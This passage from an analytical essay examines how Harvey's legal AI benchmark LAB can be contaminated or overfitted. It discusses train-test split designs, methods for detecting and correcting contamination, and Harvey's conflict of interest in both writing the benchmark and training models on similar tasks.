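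These guarantees allow many rounds of testing on a large test set but offer little protection at LAB's size. For 44 models and 120 tasks, the Ladder's formula gives an error bound of about 41 points, before any constant factors. Reducing that to five points would take more than 100,000 tasks. The guarantees cover the worst case, and the random-guess attack would not work on LAB because each submission is a set of legal documents. Grupen and colleagues also credit Hardt, among others, with helping the benchmark or related research.

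Revealing less is still useful. Vals AI publishes overall scores to two decimal places and pass rates by practice area, and each area has only five private tasks. A developer who adjusted a model after each set of scores was posted could learn something about those five tasks. Outside developers get few chances to do this, but Harvey can check its models against the private set as often as it likes.

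### New tasks in a familiar style

Grupen and colleagues designed the private set to mirror the public set's practice areas and task types, so it is a good test of whether training on public LAB tasks helps with other tasks of the same kind.

A held-out test set cannot show whether a model that adds unrequested severity ratings and timelines has learned what most partners want or only what Harvey's rubrics reward, because the private score would rise equally in both cases.

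Other kinds of test can help to tell these apart:

| Test | What it guards against | What could still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one benchmark | Recall of the exact test items | Close variants in the training data |
| Split by task family | Copying from close variants | The author's style, rubrics and judge |
| Tasks and grading by other authors | Habits suited to one benchmark | Habits suited to benchmarks in general |
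| Real matters, reviewed by lawyers | Most features peculiar to benchmarks | One firm's preferences, or luck |

A random split can be much weaker than it looks. Several LAB tasks can come from the same client matter. If a matter produced five similar tasks and a developer randomly put 70% of all tasks in the training set, the chance that a given test task had at least one sibling there would be

$$1 - 0.3^4 \approx 99\%.$$

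Splitting by task family, as the Stanford students did, puts related tasks on the same side of the split. It does not separate the training and test sets by style, because the same company wrote all the families.

Tests written by other people check more directly whether a gain is only a matter of style, but they may also measure different work. Mercor independently ran Tenet on its own hidden APEX tasks and found no clear gain. That result does not prove that Tenet's LAB improvement was only stylistic, because APEX does not require the same long search through files. The ideal comparison would use the same kind of assignment but have different people write and grade it.

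Results on real client matters come closest to what a law firm wants to know, but the matters are confidential, slow to grade and too few to detect a small improvement. A developer might reasonably use a family split during training, a test written by other authors before release, and real matters only for the final comparison between two models.

### Detecting contamination

A private test can leak when someone runs it. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the documents and instructions to the developer's servers, and using a commercial model as the judge means sending the rubric too. Developers can promise not to train on this material, but testers cannot easily check.

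GPT-3 models did notably well on FOMC, a dataset about central bank statements, although it was officially released after the cutoff for their training data. The dataset's creators had experimented with GPT-3 before the release, and Li and Flanigan (2024) suggest in *Task Contamination* that OpenAI may have used data from those experiments to update its models.

Researchers have used four methods to detect contamination. They can search the training data for test examples, prompt the model to reproduce them, or check whether its answer to an open-ended question matches the reference word for word. A match is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the test is clean, because a search can miss reformatted text and a model may not repeat what it has learned. Researchers can also compare a model's scores on datasets from before and after its training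 cutoff. This catches more contamination but also raises false alarms, since newer tests may be harder.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. OpenAI had initially said that its result on these problems was free of contamination.

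Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders should not have to rely on such detective work. A developer that publishes a test score should also publish its training data or a measure of how much the data overlap with the test, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. Only nine of the 30 models they examined met this standard. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the count may have changed, but the argument applies to any model with secret training data.

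One weakness of the proposal is that the result depends on how a developer measures overlap. Simple text searches miss paraphrased items. Zhang and colleagues did not assess the quality of each developer's method, so even a model that met their standard might have had undetected overlap.

Harvey has both the 1,750 assignments used to train Tenet and the 120 test tasks. It could measure how similar each test task is to its closest training assignment, then report Tenet's gain separately for the more and less similar halves. With 60 tasks in each half, only a large difference between the two gains would be convincing. No one outside Harvey can make this comparison.

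### Correcting a contaminated score

Someone who finds contamination still does not know what the score would have been without it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers add a few test items to the training data and record which ones. Developers can then measure how the model behaves on those items, including the probability it assigns to their text, and use this to estimate whether it has memorised others.

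Suppose a test has 100 questions and 30 of them leaked. The model gets all 30 right, along with 42 of the other 70, so it scores 72%. Dropping the leaked questions gives 42 out of 70, or 60%. But if the leaked questions were unusually hard, and the model would have got only 12 of them right without the leak, it would have scored 54% on the full test.

To deal with this, Wei and colleagues combine two estimates for each question $i$:

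$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[m_i c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is the probability that question $i$ leaked, and $c_i$ is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. The observed result, $y_i$, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the estimates of $m_i$ and $c_i$ were perfect, the formula would give 54% in the example. In practice, a second language model helps estimate $c_i$ by indicating how hard each question is.

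The researchers tested the method on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. Both models in a pair had the same training, except that one also saw test items a known number of times. The other model provided the clean score. When items had appeared at least 64 times, simple detectors almost always ranked a leaked item above a clean one. When items had appeared only once, the detectors did so 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten known items were enough to calibrate a simple detector, and calibration on one dataset often worked for another.

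That means the method takes a developer few resources, but it would not be easy to apply to LAB. The experiments used short questions with definite answers, while a model working on LAB writes long documents. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for reports it writes itself instead of training it on a reference text, so practising a task might improve the model's performance without leading it to assign unusually high probability to the task's text.

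The method also does not solve the problem of style, because Wei and colleagues treat any wider improvement a model gets from leaked items as genuine generalisation and do not correct for it. If practice on Harvey's tasks taught a model to expect severity ratings, the corrected score would still include that benefit.

Liang and colleagues avoid long-term secrecy by using each private test once. Every six months, their system makes new questions from recent scientific papers, for example by asking a model to put shuffled sentences in order. After the evaluation, they publish the questions so that others can check them. They estimate how much a model's public scores overstate its ability from the relative gap between its public score $a$ and its private score $b$:

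$$\frac{2(a-b)}{a+b}$$

Scores of 80% and 60% give 0.29. The gap could also mean that the private questions are harder or test another skill, so it is more informative to compare a model's gap with the gaps of similar models on the same two tests.

Harvey could adopt the one-time approach by retiring the 120 tasks, publishing them and writing a new set. Testers would have to rerun some older models to keep the scores comparable, but lawyers could then inspect the tasks behind the published results.

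### When the author also trains models

Harvey writes LAB, trains models on similar tasks and owns the private set. It has been open about intending LAB for both evaluation and training, and in the announcement Grupen and colleagues suggest using LAB's criteria as training rewards. A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* explains that once a company has built a benchmark, "you have something to train models against".

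The legal news site LawNext pointed out a conflict of interest when LAB came out. Harvey sells legal AI, and its team decided, in consultation with research partners, what counts as good legal work. LawNext said the legal community should keep this in mind, but did not conclude that it makes LAB unreliable.

LawNext also reported Houfu Ang's criticism that "open source" projects from well-funded legal vendors such as Harvey are mostly "Open Source theatre". Ang argues that the companies' own staff maintain nearly all of the code and that few of these projects attract lasting outside contributors. The fix for tracked changes is a small counterexample, since Vals AI wrote it and Harvey's public code now includes it. But outsiders who fix the software still have no say over the scoring criteria in the private rubrics.

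Because other organisations run the tests, there is less reason to suspect that Harvey's interests might lead it to misreport its competitors' scores. Artificial Analysis has also changed the scoring rules. It developed the hallucination check with Harvey, whose studies had found that hallucinations strongly affect which work lawyers prefer, so the collaboration made the test stricter in a way that matters to lawyers.

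The reply is weaker for Harvey's own model, Tenet, which does not appear on Vals AI's November leaderboard and whose LAB score comes from Harvey. Harvey also ran every model itself on LAB Contracts, which has no public leaderboard. Even if Vals AI tested Tenet, it would use tasks that Harvey wrote.

There is no evidence that Harvey trained Tenet on the private tasks. Its advantage could arise without misconduct, because people who have written or reviewed the private rubrics know what a good LAB report should contain and may design training assignments with the same ideas in mind.

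Harvey could give Vals AI access to Tenet, as it gave Mercor access for APEX. This would show how Tenet compares with Kimi K3 under identical conditions. To test whether Tenet benefits from familiarity with how Harvey writes tasks, Harvey could also pay another organisation to hire lawyers, write new assignments in LAB's published format and keep them from Harvey's staff. If Tenet beat Kimi K3 by a similar margin on those assignments, that familiarity could not explain much of the gain.
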